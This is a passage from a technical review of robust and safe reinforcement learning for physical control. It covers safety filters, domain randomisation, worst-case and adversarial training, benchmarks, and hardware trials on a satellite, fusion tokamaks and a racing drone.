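Learning the barrier from data reduces the manual work but does not eliminate it. PECTS learns from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. For the point mass, which cannot stop instantly, the designers programmed that sensor to enlarge the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its approach speed, in effect supplying the stopping-distance formula by hand. Kaypak and colleagues list this reliance on complex sensors as a limitation.

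### Policies that come to rely on the filter

A policy that always commands 4 metres per second towards the wall earns the same reward as one that slows down by itself, because the filter caps both. Training therefore doesn't teach the policy to slow down, and if the filter fails, nothing else slows the vehicle. One response is to train the policy on the filter's corrections. CAPSULE trains a second network on past corrections and applies its predictions in advance, so the filter has to correct less.

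*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) instead keeps the filter permanently and trains the policy through it. Its four-legged robot detects obstacles with 120 laser beams. The filter simulates a stopping manoeuvre and checks the distance to each detected obstacle at 20 future moments, which gives 2,400 conditions. It combines these into one barrier with a closed-form correction, using a smooth approximation of their minimum that never exceeds the true minimum.

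During training, the algorithm accounts for how the filter changes each command. When the filter is active, a small change in the policy's command alters the final command by

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial u_\pi}=I-\frac{a\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

The second term cancels any change in the direction that the filter controls. Pushing harder towards an obstacle therefore has no effect, and the policy learns to look for reward in other directions. When Cinun and Hu replaced this expression with the identity matrix $I$, as if the filter were absent, the success rate in the least familiar simulated environments fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

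With the correct expression, the policy reached 90% success in training with 30.6% fewer interactions than the same algorithm without a filter. On two real courses, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of runs. The safety theorem applies to a simplified continuous-time model of the robot's position and heading, and covers the stopping manoeuvre only at the 20 sampled moments. It does not cover the leg dynamics, errors in the laser readings or the time between decisions.

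## Simulation experiments on randomised and adversarial training

A barrier certificate holds only for the equations the designer wrote down, and for legged robots and robot arms those equations usually simplify the real dynamics. Many researchers therefore forgo a proof and train the policy on many simulators with different physical parameters, test it on others, and report the scores. The methods differ mainly in which simulators they use for training and how much weight they give each one.

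### Average, tail and worst case

Let $\mu$ be the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction, let $\rho$ be the distribution they come from, and let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under those parameters. Designers choose between three objectives:

$$\text{average: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi,\mu)\right] \qquad \text{tail: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi,\mu)\mid J(\pi,\mu)\le q_\varepsilon\right] \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_\pi \min_\mu J(\pi,\mu)$$

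Here $q_\varepsilon$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of models from the rest. Suppose a drone may have any of ten equally likely masses, a score of 20 means a crash, and three policies perform as follows.

| Policy | Scores on the ten masses | Average | Average of the worst fifth | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 100 on nine, 20 on one | 92 | 60 | 20 |
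| Moderate | 90 on eight, 85 and 65 on the others | 87 | 75 | 65 |
| Slow | 72 on all ten | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Each objective picks a different policy. Domain randomisation maximises the average, so it picks the fast policy, which crashes with one mass in ten.

### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation requires only a small change to an ordinary training program. At the start of each episode (one run of the simulation), the program draws a new set of parameters for the simulator. The policy then acts until the episode ends, and a standard algorithm updates the networks from the recorded data.

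In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this loop to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. They also varied the time between actions and added sensor noise. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster. They gave the parameters to a second network, which estimated the value of the policy's actions during training, but not to the policy itself.

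A policy trained on a single simulator succeeded in 51% of 100 simulated episodes with random parameters, and the same kind of network trained with randomisation succeeded in 83%. Adding the last eight states and actions to the policy's input raised this to 87%, and a recurrent network reached 91%.

### Training on the worst runs

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) adds a selection step to the training loop. Before each update, it draws 240 models, runs one episode on each and sorts the episodes by total reward. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it then updates the policy using only the worst 24. It keeps every episode for the first half of training because selecting from the start made learning unstable. An untrained policy still needs to discover what works, and its worst episodes provide little information about that. The selection only approximates the tail objective because, with one episode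 per model, the worst tenth includes unlucky runs on easy models as well as typical runs on hard ones.

The main experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. The researchers then varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and tested each policy on a grid of models.

| Episodes used for updates | Mean reward | 25th percentile | 10th percentile |
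| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, from a single model | 1,710 | 646 | 414 |
| All, from randomised models | 3,224 | 1,928 | 1,354 |
| Worst tenth, from randomised models | 3,063 | 3,223 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth, from randomised models | 2,889 | 2,841 | 2,633 |

A reward above 2,500 roughly means that the robot kept hopping for the whole episode. By this measure, the robot trained with plain randomisation fell in more than a quarter of the tests, despite having the highest mean reward. Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean by 5% and reduced falls to between 5% and 10% of tests. Narrowing training to the worst twentieth lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile, possibly because each update then relied on only 12 episodes.

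Rajeswaran and colleagues also held the torso mass fixed in training and varied it only in testing. They trained the policy on the worst tenth of trajectories while varying the other three parameters. It still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had also varied in training. In this case, robustness to errors in some parameters carried over to errors in another.

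### Training against a learned adversary

Listing every parameter that might be wrong is impractical for a complicated machine. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For instance, higher friction than expected resembles a force on the robot's foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands the most harmful forces might therefore also withstand errors in the modelled friction.

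Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains a second network, the adversary, to apply disturbing forces to the simulated robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. A limit on the force determines how cautious the policy becomes. With a limit of zero, this is ordinary training, and with a very high limit, the robot can never complete its task and learns nothing useful.

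Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of several simulated robots. Even without disturbances, on the two-legged robots HalfCheetah and Walker, the best adversarially trained policy earned 7% and 8% more reward, respectively, than the best policy trained without an adversary. The two were practically equal on Hopper and a swimming robot. When the researchers changed torso mass and friction, the adversarially trained policies generally lost less reward. However, the comparison policies had trained on one fixed model, so the experiment did not test whether adversarial training is better than training with random variation.

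Later work found problems in the training loop. Simply alternating policy and adversary updates can destabilise even the one-state linear system described earlier. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that making the two rewards exact opposites can also produce overly cautious policies. It gives the adversary a different objective, which keeps the task hard but solvable, and the policy's update accounts for the adversary's likely response. Training became more stable in simulated robot and motorway-merging tasks.

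*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, addresses the opposite failure, in which the adversary is too weak. When the adversary's reward is exactly the negative of the policy's, the adversary is not guaranteed to keep improving. If it stays weak, the policy learns little beyond how to beat that particular adversary. The method therefore gives the adversary a separate reward for causing safety failures.

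An adversary that chooses the next state directly can be too strong in another way. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a gust moves a drone to a nearby state, whereas common uncertainty sets allow a jump to any state. They restrict the adversary to the set $N(s)$ of states that the nominal model can reach in one step from $s$. In the update rule of Wang and Zou, where the adversary controls a share $R$ of each transition, the last term becomes

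$$\gamma R \min_{x\in N(s)} V(x).$$

Unlike the original term, this one is lower in states that border dangerous ones, which discourages the policy from visiting them. Finding the worst neighbour is hard when states are continuous, so Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic agent to estimate it from ordinary training data. They report that their method earns higher rewards than standard and earlier robust algorithms when the test simulator differs from the training one.

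### Policies that infer the parameters

For some errors, it makes no difference whether the designer optimises the average or the worst case. Suppose the altitude-holding drone from the opening example weighs between 30 and 40 grams, with every mass equally likely, and its policy adds 1 newton of thrust per metre of height error. A policy that reacts only to current height and speed must use the same hover thrust for every mass. Setting that thrust for 35 grams minimises both the average squared error and the worst error, and the drone then settles up to 4.9 centimetres from its target. To reduce these errors without changing how it reacts to height errors, the policy needs information about the mass.

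*Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) splits this problem between two networks. The first is a policy that trains on randomly drawn models and receives each model's true parameters as an extra input. Its objective is still an average over models, but it can behave differently on each one. The second network then learns to predict the parameters from the last few states and actions. After training, its prediction replaces the true values.

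At first, the combination performed much worse than the policy with true parameters. The estimator had been trained only on movements produced by a policy that was given the correct values. In use, any small estimation error changed the robot's commands, which led to movements outside the training data and so to larger errors. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the policy on the estimator's output while the simulator kept the true parameters. They added the resulting data to the training set and repeated the process three to five times. The combination then performed nearly as well as the policy with true parameters on four simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and an arm throwing a block.

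On models outside the training range, the policy did better with the estimator than with the true parameters, possibly because true values outside the range are unfamiliar to the policy, while the estimator tends to output familiar values that produce similar motion. If so, the estimates are useful for control but don't reliably measure the drone's actual parameters, and engineers should not use them to decide whether it is overloaded.

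This approach requires the designer to name the relevant parameters in advance. Peng and colleagues avoid this by using a recurrent policy, whose memory can store any useful information about the dynamics.

A slower form of inference updates the training distribution between episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues started with a distribution far from the parameters of a simulated target robot. After each episode on the target, they gave more weight to models that explained the observed motion and retrained the policy. The robot could hop without falling after five episodes and had a good policy after 11, while learning from scratch would have taken more than 20,000. On a real machine, though, the first episodes would be the dangerous ones, because the policy would still be fitted to the wrong robot.

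### Specialised methods against plain randomisation

Until recently, most papers tested their own method on their own choice of tasks. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark of six simulated robots and compared five training methods on five of them. The baseline was TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, trained only on the nominal model. The others were domain randomisation, RARL, M2TD3 (Tanabe and colleagues, 2022), and a method whose adversary alters the policy's commands. In M2TD3, a network estimates the value of each action under any physical parameters in the set. The adversary looks for the parameters that minimise this value, and the policy looks for the action that maximises it.

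Each policy was trained for five million steps and then tested on a grid of models with three altered parameters. The scores in the table are averages over ten training runs, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every robot.

| Robot | Randomisation, worst case | RARL, worst case | Randomisation, average | RARL, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
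| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

Randomisation had the best average score on all five robots, partly because the test averaged over the same range of models that randomisation trains on. In the worst case, M2TD3 gained about twice as much over the baseline as randomisation did. RARL gained less than randomisation overall, and on three robots it averaged below ordinary training, which contradicts the encouraging results of the original experiment. The method with altered commands scored −0.58 on both measures.

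M2TD3's worst-case advantage is less certain than it appears from the means. On HumanoidStandup, where a humanoid has to get up from the floor, the scores varied by 3 to 4 units between training runs, too much to support any conclusion. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the difference between M2TD3 and randomisation clearly exceeds chance variation only on Ant, a four-legged robot. It is borderline on Walker and negligible on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced that caution brings no benefit.

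The parameter ranges also affect the result. The mass of Ant's front left leg varies from 0.25 to 75 times its nominal value, and no manufactured robot differs from its specification by that much. Hopper's torso has a nominal mass of 3.53, but its range stops at 3.0, so the test never includes the model the baseline was trained on. *RRLS* took the ranges from the work that introduced M2TD3, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses the same ones for three of the robots. Because such experiments share parameter ranges, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

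M2TD3 and EPOpt draw models from the same parameter ranges as domain randomisation but give more weight to those on which the policy performs worst. The evidence for this approach is much stronger than the evidence for training with an adversary that pushes the robot or interferes with its commands. The approach mainly helps a designer who cares about performance on the worst models and can list the parameters that may vary.

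### Safety limits instead of reward

A policy can earn high reward and still violate constraints, as the falling hopper shows. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measured safety separately from reward on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety constraints. They compared existing methods with their own, which needs only one training simulator.

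Their method alters recorded data instead of the simulator. For a recorded step from state $s$ to $s'$, it creates five versions of the next state:

$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)(1+x),$$

where $x$ is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each state variable. If a drone dropped 10 centimetres in one step, for example, the altered versions drop between 8 and 12. The method estimates the value of each version, sorts the five estimates from worst to best, and averages them with weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. Queeney and Benosman proved that exact averaging of this kind is equivalent to planning against the worst distribution in a certain set, with no adversary to train.

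The experiments tested the policies in simulators with altered parameters. Cost is the number of steps that violate the constraint, and both reward and cost are given relative to those of a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Policies within the safety budget | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered data, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
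| Altered data, more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Randomisation of the parameter that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomisation of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that sometimes replaces the action | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Randomisation again earned the most reward, but only when the designers had correctly guessed which parameter would change. Randomising the wrong parameter brought almost no benefit. The result for the hopper, which tolerated changes in mass that it had not seen in training, is more encouraging, but that hopper had trained with three varying parameters and on its worst episodes.

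Most of the new method's gain came from altering the data, which raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74% even without weighting the bad outcomes. Adding the weighting raised it by another six percentage points. With five training runs per task, the differences between 76%, 80% and 82% are too small for a firm ranking. An adversary that interferes with the policy's actions ranked first in this experiment, but a similar one ranked last in *RRLS*. The two experiments used different tasks, adversary strengths and measures, any of which could explain the reversal.

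A policy counted as safe if it broke the limit in no more than 100 of an episode's 1,000 steps on average. By the same standard, a drone could spend an average of six seconds of every minute below its minimum altitude. This is the weakest of the three safety levels that Brunke and colleagues define, yet a fifth of the risk-averse policies failed to meet it.

### Disturbances in training and only in testing

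*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with over sixty tasks, including some for walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of cooperating agents. A task can alter what the policy observes (including its reward), the actions it takes, and the environment, for example with a longer torso, stronger wind or a second arm that gets in the way. These disruptions can be random or adversarial, and occur at every step or only occasionally.

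The benchmark distinguishes two situations that other experiments often mix. In one, a disturbance is present during both training and testing, so the policy can learn to deal with it. In the other, the disturbance appears only in testing, which is closer to an unexpected fault. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of PPO, a widely used algorithm, on HalfCheetah. PPO's reward fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell most when the noise appeared only in testing.

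Algorithms designed for changing conditions also lost performance. One of them, OMPO, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied than when they were constant, even though it trained with these changes throughout. It also did worse on Hopper when the lengths of the robot's torso and foot varied. In robot-arm tasks where the position of a door or the colour of an object varied, another robust method earned a steadier reward than two competitors but took longer to train.

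Among the safe algorithms, CRPO deteriorated quickly with noise in the actions or in the reported safety cost, while PCRPO held up and sometimes did better than without noise. Both lost reward when the researchers disturbed the robot's observations instead. Queeney and Benosman built all the methods in their comparison on CRPO, and its weakness here is consistent with the 51% in their baseline.

For an adversarial test, Gu and colleagues gave a large language model the robot's state and reward and asked it to alter the state slightly. This reduced PPO's reward more than uniform random noise did, and more frequent attacks reduced it further. Testing with random noise therefore underestimates the harm a well-chosen disturbance can do, even when the adversary has had no training on the task.

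The experiments do not compare the robust algorithms with domain randomisation, the simplest alternative, so they leave open whether the robust algorithms are better. Some of the disturbances are also physically odd, such as gravity in the Ant task swinging between its normal strength and twice that. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey since revised, describes both benchmarks as promising but young, with limited adoption so far.

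### Learned policies and classical controllers

The comparisons above test only learning methods on the altered models, with no H-infinity controller or other classical design, so they don't show whether an engineer should replace an existing controller with a learned policy. Classical designs are missing partly because the experiments include hopping and walking robots, whose feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. A linear controller designed for one operating point covers little of that motion.

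The drone with an unknown mass is an easier case. A conventional altitude controller that acts on accumulated error removes the 4.9-centimetre offset for every mass at which the loop stays stable. A learned policy needs a memory and many randomised episodes to learn to do the same, but it may also learn to handle nonlinear effects that the conventional controller ignores.

Two experiments described earlier compare learned and classical control under the same mismatch, with opposite results. In Doyle's example, learned controllers trained with a randomised actuator had larger margins than the classical LQG controller. On the cart and pole, a recurrent network trained on the full range of pole masses made the loop unstable for light poles when added to a conventional controller. The LQG controller was optimised for average cost, not robustness, so it is a poor representative of classical design.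 A fair test would let the control engineer design for the same parameter ranges used to train the learned controller.

This comparison matters in flight control because H-infinity controllers are already widely used there. Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, attributes this to their mathematical guarantees on stability and robustness. Engineers normally tune them for particular flight conditions, using a linear model of the aircraft at each, and they may not cover its full operating range. A fault such as a damaged actuator can also change the dynamics more suddenly and severely than the designer's uncertainty set allows.

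To handle such a fault, a reinforcement learning policy can train in advance on many simulated faulty aircraft, or it can keep learning in flight. The first approach requires a simulator that represents the faults correctly. In the second, most algorithms do not guarantee that the aircraft remains stable while they learn, and some can destabilise it. Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha uses reinforcement learning to compute an H-infinity controller from measurements, so the controller can adapt to a fault without a model of the damaged aircraft.

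### Combinations that sampling misses

In these experiments, the worst case is the worst model tested. A computer can easily test all 1,000 models in a grid with ten values for each of three parameters. The same grid over the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomised would have $10^{95}$ models, so random sampling is the only practical option.

The training run contained about a million episodes. Suppose a policy fails only when six particular parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the draws are independent, this happens once in a million episodes on average, so the policy would encounter it about once during training, and a test of 100 episodes would almost certainly miss it. Passing all 100 random tests is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

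A learned adversary searches for such combinations deliberately and may find them much faster. But the true worst-case reward may be lower than the lowest reward it finds. If it finds no such combinations, the policy may be robust or the adversary may be weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Both randomised and adversarial training stay within the simulator's equations. Peng, Rajeswaran, Pinto and Zouitine and their colleagues all used the physics simulator MuJoCo. Changing its friction coefficient makes a surface more or less slippery but does not change the formula for contact between two bodies. If that formula omits an effect, the effect is missing from both training and testing, so the scores cannot show that it is missing. Peng and colleagues' policy trained on a single simulator succeeded in 51% of the randomised simulations but failed in all ten attempts on the real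 arm.

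## Trials of simulation-trained controllers on physical systems

Hardware tests include every effect that the simulator's equations omit, but they are few and usually short. The best-documented ones involve a satellite, two fusion machines and a racing drone. In all of them the policy's weights stayed fixed during operation, whereas the Berkeley quadrotors learned in flight.

### A satellite turning in orbit

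*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first neural network controller to turn a satellite in orbit. The network learned entirely in simulation. The satellite, InnoCube, is a 4.2-kilogram research satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. It turns by changing the speed of three reaction wheels, small motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. The network commands the wheels once a second.

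The team built the simulator from the satellite's design drawings and the specifications and tests of its components. To measure sensor noise, they cooled a ground model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and recorded its sensor readings as it warmed up. After launch, they used telemetry to refine the estimates of inertia and to measure the satellite's own magnetism, which makes it turn in the Earth's magnetic field. This magnetism was unexpectedly strong. The training program varied the inertia by up to 15% per axis, although the final estimate differed from the design drawings by at most 2.5%. It also varied the orbit, the sensor errors and the error in cancelling the magnetism.

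After launch, the operators tightened the safety limits. The wheels can reach 16,400 revolutions per minute, but the operators limited them to 1,500 and capped the satellite's rotation at 20 degrees per second. The network had trained without these limits, but on 30 October 2025 it completed its first manoeuvre in 114 seconds, with software clipping its commands. The team then continued training the network in simulation with the limits included, and flew the new version in December.

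Unlike the simulated wheels, each real wheel failed to respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds after switch-on. At low speed, a wheel also sometimes failed to respond for several seconds, and its speed reading could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when nothing had changed. The team also had to cancel the satellite's magnetism with one set of coils instead of two. This left roughly a quarter of the magnetism on the worst axis, close to the 25% error that the training covered. The team did not correct the simulator for these differences because they wanted to test whether the policy would still work.

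It did, though slowly. A manoeuvre counted as successful if the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| | Learned policy | Satellite's standard controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes in a sequence built around one repeated turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Successes in a sequence of different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Error limit at which every manoeuvre succeeds | 1° | 1.8° and 2.0° |

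In the first sequence, the policy took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in orbit (66 on average), compared with 14 to 38 seconds (34 on average) in a simulation of the same manoeuvres. The mismatch roughly doubled the settling time but barely affected the final accuracy.

The comparison with the standard controller says little about learned and classical control in general. The satellite's original mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees at best, so the engineers had tuned this controller by hand without aiming for high performance, and nobody retuned it after launch. Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference and not as a competitor. For a turn about one axis, its command is roughly

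$$\tau = -k_p \sin(\theta/2) - k_d\,\omega,$$

where $\theta$ is the error, $\omega$ the rotation rate, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. With the published gains, a 1-degree error in roll produces a command of about 7 millionths of a newton-metre. The smallest torque in the final simulator settings is 15 millionths, so the roll error has to reach about 2 degrees before the wheel responds. Most of the standard controller's error was indeed in roll. A higher gain on that axis might have closed much of the gap.

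Another limit is that the experiment measured only how well the policy followed its sensors, not where the satellite was pointing. The satellite calculated its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings, and the same calculation produced the reported errors, so a constant gyroscope error would slowly turn the satellite without showing up in the results. In the vacuum-chamber tests, the typical constant error on one axis was about 0.08 degrees per second, which amounts to 8 degrees in 100 seconds if calibration removes none of it.

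A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared telemetry with the limits and was set to switch off the policy if the satellite exceeded one. The satellite would then have drifted safely, because it has solar panels on all four long sides. The Safety Cage never had to intervene. Unsupervised sessions were also limited to 15 minutes, so the policy was never tested on the slower task of bringing the wheels back to a suitable speed, which takes more than half an hour.

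*World Premiere in Space* (2025), a University of Würzburg press release from before the December tests, says the team had shown that AI can be "reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". A few short manoeuvres on a satellite that can safely tumble do not support this claim.

### Plasma in the TCV tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. The controller adjusts the currents in magnetic coils to keep the plasma in the intended position and shape. Tall, narrow plasmas hold heat better but are vertically unstable. If control fails, it can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that can damage a large machine.

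Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, tested learned policies on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. A conventional design combines several controllers with a real-time calculation of the plasma's shape. Their policy replaced these with one network, which took 92 magnetic and electrical measurements as input and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

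The simulator calculated the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, and the currents in the coils and the vessel. It did not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, but represented these processes with a few adjustable parameters, including the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and how strongly its current concentrates in the centre. For each training episode, the researchers drew new parameter values from ranges based on earlier experiments. They also modelled noise and delay in the sensors, and delay and voltage errors in the power supplies. Training took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

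The TCV researchers used what they call learned-region avoidance to handle errors they knew about but did not model. They penalised the policy for entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly, or ended the episode there with a large penalty. For example, when the current in a real coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the power supply can get stuck at zero. The researchers penalised currents near zero in the reward, and the policy learned to cross zero with a higher voltage. Dyna-SAuR, described earlier, also penalises untrusted states, but it finds them by comparing several learned models, whereas engineers at TCV had to identify them in advance.

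Each experiment began under a conventional controller, which handed over to the policy at a set time. The researchers considered a reasonable target to be errors of at most 5 kiloamperes in plasma current and 2 centimetres in shape. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic sequence of changes in current, height and shape | 0.62 | 0.75 |
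| Very tall plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D-shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

All five met the target without any adjustment to the networks after training. The method used to reconstruct the plasma's shape is accurate to about 1 centimetre, so it cannot reliably measure the smallest shape errors. The policy also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, which nobody had done on TCV before.

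This is strong evidence that a simplified simulator can be good enough. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because Degrave and colleagues report errors for individual experiments but no success rate. They did repeat the heated experiment without heating, and the policy performed similarly until the time when heating would have begun. They warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions needs a fallback controller or an automatic shutdown.

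Some quantities also settled slightly off target, like the drone whose controller assumed the wrong mass. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) gave the policy the present error and the accumulated past error as extra inputs, which substantially reduced the lasting error in plasma current. Changes to the reward improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and new experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

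### Later fusion trials

On DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, researchers found a simulator error through hardware tests and changed the training in response, which is unusual. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained four policies to control 18 coils. Their first simulator did not include the external heating that the real machine uses. They instead started episodes at different temperatures, and the simulated plasma cooled every time.

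One of these policies was run on the real machine with more heating than in the reference experiment. It kept the plasma centred but let its outer edge move much closer to the wall. The plasma's pressure was higher than in training, and the policy drove 15% less total current through the coils. The researchers trained the next two policies with measured temperature and density profiles, which they multiplied by a random factor and held constant during each episode. These policies kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position.

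The improvement may have come from the change in the simulator, but the later policies also trained on a different reference plasma and more starting states, which could also have helped. Their remaining errors clustered around values other than zero, which suggests that the simulator still had a systematic error. The largest error, about 4 centimetres, was in the vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. That position depends on currents near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control.

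The standard system started each discharge (one run of the machine), and the policy took over partway through, often near the end to avoid disturbing other experiments. A separate fast controller for vertical position could stay on. In one discharge, the researchers turned this controller off after the policy had taken over, and control did not get worse. The error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of the policy's control in each of 11 discharges, which excludes the effects of sudden changes.

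Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to other parts of plasma control. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed tearing instabilities at DIII-D, and *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) addressed safe plasma shutdown. Adoption lags behind these demonstrations. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping at TCV with a neural controller related to deep reinforcement learning, but lists routine operation as future work.

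Simulation studies can report failures more fully. The developers of the DIII-D policies have also trained a policy to bring the plasma of the Chinese tokamak EAST from a small initial state to its full current and shape. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested it on 1,024 simulated targets. The policy held the intended type of plasma to the end for 58% of the targets, but for only 28% of those with the highest currents. The researchers believe many of the failed targets are physically out of reach without extra heating, a limit that a list of successful discharges would not have shown.

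### The Swift racing drone

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used real flights to correct their simulator. Their drone, Swift, weighs 870 grams and can produce thrust of about four times its weight. It raced three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. A conventional flight controller turned the policy's thrust and rotation commands into motor commands.

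The researchers started with a detailed simulator that modeled the battery, the flight controller, and aerodynamic forces fitted to flight data. It reproduced the flight controller's motor commands to within 1%. They trained a first policy and flew it for three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras measured the drone's true motion. The measurements revealed errors in both the simulated physics and the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation.

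For the physics, they added a correction to the simulated acceleration:

$$a = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c).$$

Here $s$ is the drone's state, $c$ is the commanded thrust divided by the drone's mass, and $a_{\text{res}}$ is the average error at the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. Such a correction is called a residual model, and it accounts for missing forces even if their cause is unknown.

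The error in the drone's estimates was less predictable, so the researchers modelled it with Gaussian processes. For each simulated flight, they sampled a random error that changed smoothly over time, like the drift that motion blur causes in real position estimates. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. Repeating the procedure with data from the improved policy changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

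Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in two it was slower. Swift therefore collided with something in at least 8 of 25 races. That record is competitive in drone racing, where pilots often take such risks, but it would be unacceptable for a delivery drone. Kaufmann and colleagues describe no backup controller for the races.

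The reward partly explains the collisions. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, but the policy receives no information about its opponent and always flies to minimize its expected time. Swift also depends on the track looking the same as it did during data collection, so a change in lighting can make it fail. The human pilots could continue after a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift had not learned to do so.

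The researchers tested alternatives to residual models in simulation. A policy trained in an idealised simulator, one trained with domain randomisation, and a predictive controller following a precomputed path all completed the course under ideal conditions. None finished a lap when the test included realistic aerodynamic forces or errors in the drone's estimates. Swift's policy finished in every case, but the comparison favoured it because the estimation errors came from the same model used in its training. When the others also had access to this model, they completed more of the course, but only Swift's policy completed it reliably. The result shows how valuable data from the right track can be, but not that residual models beat well-chosen randomisation on a track where nobody has flown.

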